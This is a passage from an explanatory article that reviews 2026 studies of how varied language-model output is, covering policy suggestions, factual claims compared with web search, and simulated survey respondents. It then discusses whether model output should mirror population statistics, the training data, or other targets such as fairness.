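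Peter and colleagues see a preference for technical fixes over social change. Their climate results fit that interpretation, but their second experiment, on poverty and homelessness, had mixed results. Post-training made landlord reform and pension reform rarer but universal basic income much more common. Basic income is hardly a technical fix, and in the climate experiment it was one of the terms in the suppressed category of alternative economic systems. Which policies disappear seems to depend at least as much on the question as on a general aversion to radical policies.

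The wording of the prompts is another weakness. They called for the "best concrete" solution, and the post-trained Olmo 3 model once recommended a building made of reinforced concrete. More importantly, most prompts required a single best or most promising answer in one sentence. A model that always names renewable energy might still name nuclear power as its second choice. Asking for a list of approaches would show whether the other topics are missing or only ranked lower.

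### Factual claims and web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* breaks output down further, into individual claims. It covers 27 models and 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. For each topic, each model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that entailed each other. The researchers then computed an effective number of claims for each topic.

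The researchers cut each model's sample to the same estimated coverage, the share of the source's output made up of claims already in the sample. Equal sample sizes would make the comparison unfair, because a more varied source needs more samples to reveal its rare claims. The researchers estimate coverage mainly from claims that appear only once. If 300 of 1,000 sampled claims appear only once, roughly 30 percent of the source's next claims would probably be new, so coverage is about 70 percent.

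The models' effective number of claims per topic averaged about 940 from memory and 1,600 when software supplied them with passages from web pages. The top 40 Google results had 3,110, which is 18.7 percent more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied system. This difference is a lower bound, because the search results had lower coverage than the models' output.

Diversity has nevertheless increased over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones, and Peter and colleagues found the same for climate policies.

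The researchers matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the output reflected significantly more of the variety in the English article than in the local one, and the reverse was true for none. The prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show whether asking in Hindi or Portuguese would produce output closer to the local-language article.

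The search comparison sets one model's output beside 40 pages, probably by many different authors, so it measures what someone would lose by replacing search with a single model. Some of the extra variety on the web may be errors. The researchers also chose only topics with reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, which excludes the obscure subjects where losses could be greatest.

### Survey answers: the average and the spread

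Survey researchers increasingly test models as simulated respondents. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on new questions. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area, including their answers to 258 earlier questions, and had it answer 22 new questions as each person. They published the predictions before the real survey, so the model could not have memorized the results.

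The model predicted how the questions would rank by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking. It was worse at predicting which questions would divide people, with a correlation of 0.31, whereas two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.92. The simulated answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people, which may be partly due to the low temperature of 0.3.

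Other tests also find that model answers vary too little. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model's answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 92.4 percent of outcomes. The median ratio of model to human standard deviation was 0.49, which corresponds to about a quarter of the human variance.

How well models match human answers also depends on the type of question. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 in which people chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The best models predicted the split among three brands well. Some models also came reasonably close to the average number of packs people chose, but none matched the distribution. The best model's distribution was 1.47 packs away from the human one on average, while using the pooled human answers as the prediction for every promotion gave a distance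 of 0.64. That baseline requires human data, which someone simulating a survey usually lacks.

A model can match the overall spread of human answers and still lose variety within groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well but made answers far too predictable from demographic group. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but in the most extreme case they explained about 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers.

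Variance has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

In this example, 98.5 percent of the variance among real people lies within political groups, compared with 33 percent in the model's answers. If the total variance is the same, about two-thirds of the disagreement among people with similar politics is missing from the model's answers, replaced by exaggerated differences between groups. The worker profiles similarly show too little variety within occupations and too much contrast between them.

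This distortion can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues calculated that a team using simulated answers to choose which group to target would pick the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases. More capable models did not solve the problem.

Models can also give rare answers too much probability, as they did in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) when estimating how security experts would answer a survey. Those models gave a full distribution of answers, whereas GPT-4.1 in the Baltimore study answered as one person at a time. The order and labels of the options can also strongly affect the answers. According to earlier research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), correcting for these effects moves the answers toward an equal split, so part of what looks like a model's opinion may come from the format of the question.

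### Why the audits can't blame the corpus

Van der Linden and colleagues found similar patterns in models from American, Chinese and French companies and suggest that shared training data is a likely cause. It may well be, but similar post-training or training on text from one another's models could also produce similar output. None of the audits of workers, patients or survey answers compares the output with the models' training text.

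A fair test would use an open model such as Olmo 3. Researchers could count how often its published corpus describes Black engineers or Hispanic housekeepers, then give the model the same prompts after each stage of training. If the base model matched the corpus and the post-trained model did not, post-training would be responsible for the difference. Peter and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 and seven other model families, but they did not count how often each topic appears in a corpus.

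Closed models also make audits hard to repeat. Companies had already retired some of the model versions in the worker study by the time the researchers wrote about testing other prompts and temperatures.

### Whether output should mirror the world, the data or neither

The audits measure how far model output is from a reference, but matching the reference isn't necessarily the goal. Among full-time workers in the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, men earn a median of $7,592 more than women. Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries. A novelist might see nothing wrong with that, but an economist who used the profiles as data would miss the pay gap. Similarly, some people would welcome the overrepresentation of women among engineers as an aspiration, while others would call it inaccurate.

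Matching the world is the natural goal when output stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey, but someone still has to choose which description of the world to match. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics on age, sex and region. Every subgroup's share was within 1.81 percentage points of the April 2026 resident register, and the same profiles were within 0.56 points of the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Song and Hong also point out that correct demographics don't guarantee correct answers, because the simulated people within each group may still respond unlike real ones.

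Comparing a model's output with its training data helps show where a change occurred, but matching that data is harder to defend as a goal. A model that matched it would reproduce the corpus's exaggerations and omissions, including the loss of dialects and languages that filters remove.

A third possibility is to aim for neither. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) fine-tuned a small model to bring its survey answers closer to people's, but notes that developers could instead choose a target such as fairness. Equal representation is one such target, though it can fail badly where accuracy matters, as when Google's image generator produced pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers.

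For advice on policy, covering the range of views may matter more than matching their proportions. Peter and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism, in which views appear in the same proportions as in a population, from Overton pluralism, in which output covers the range of reasonable views. A useful answer about climate policy could mention nuclear power and economic reform without giving each the share of attention it gets in the press, though someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

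The best target therefore depends on the use. One typical patient may be enough to illustrate a disease, but a hundred cases that all show the same kind of patient would mislead students about who gets it. Pew Research Center is stricter about public opinion. It accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but argues that a central point of polling is to ask real people what they think.
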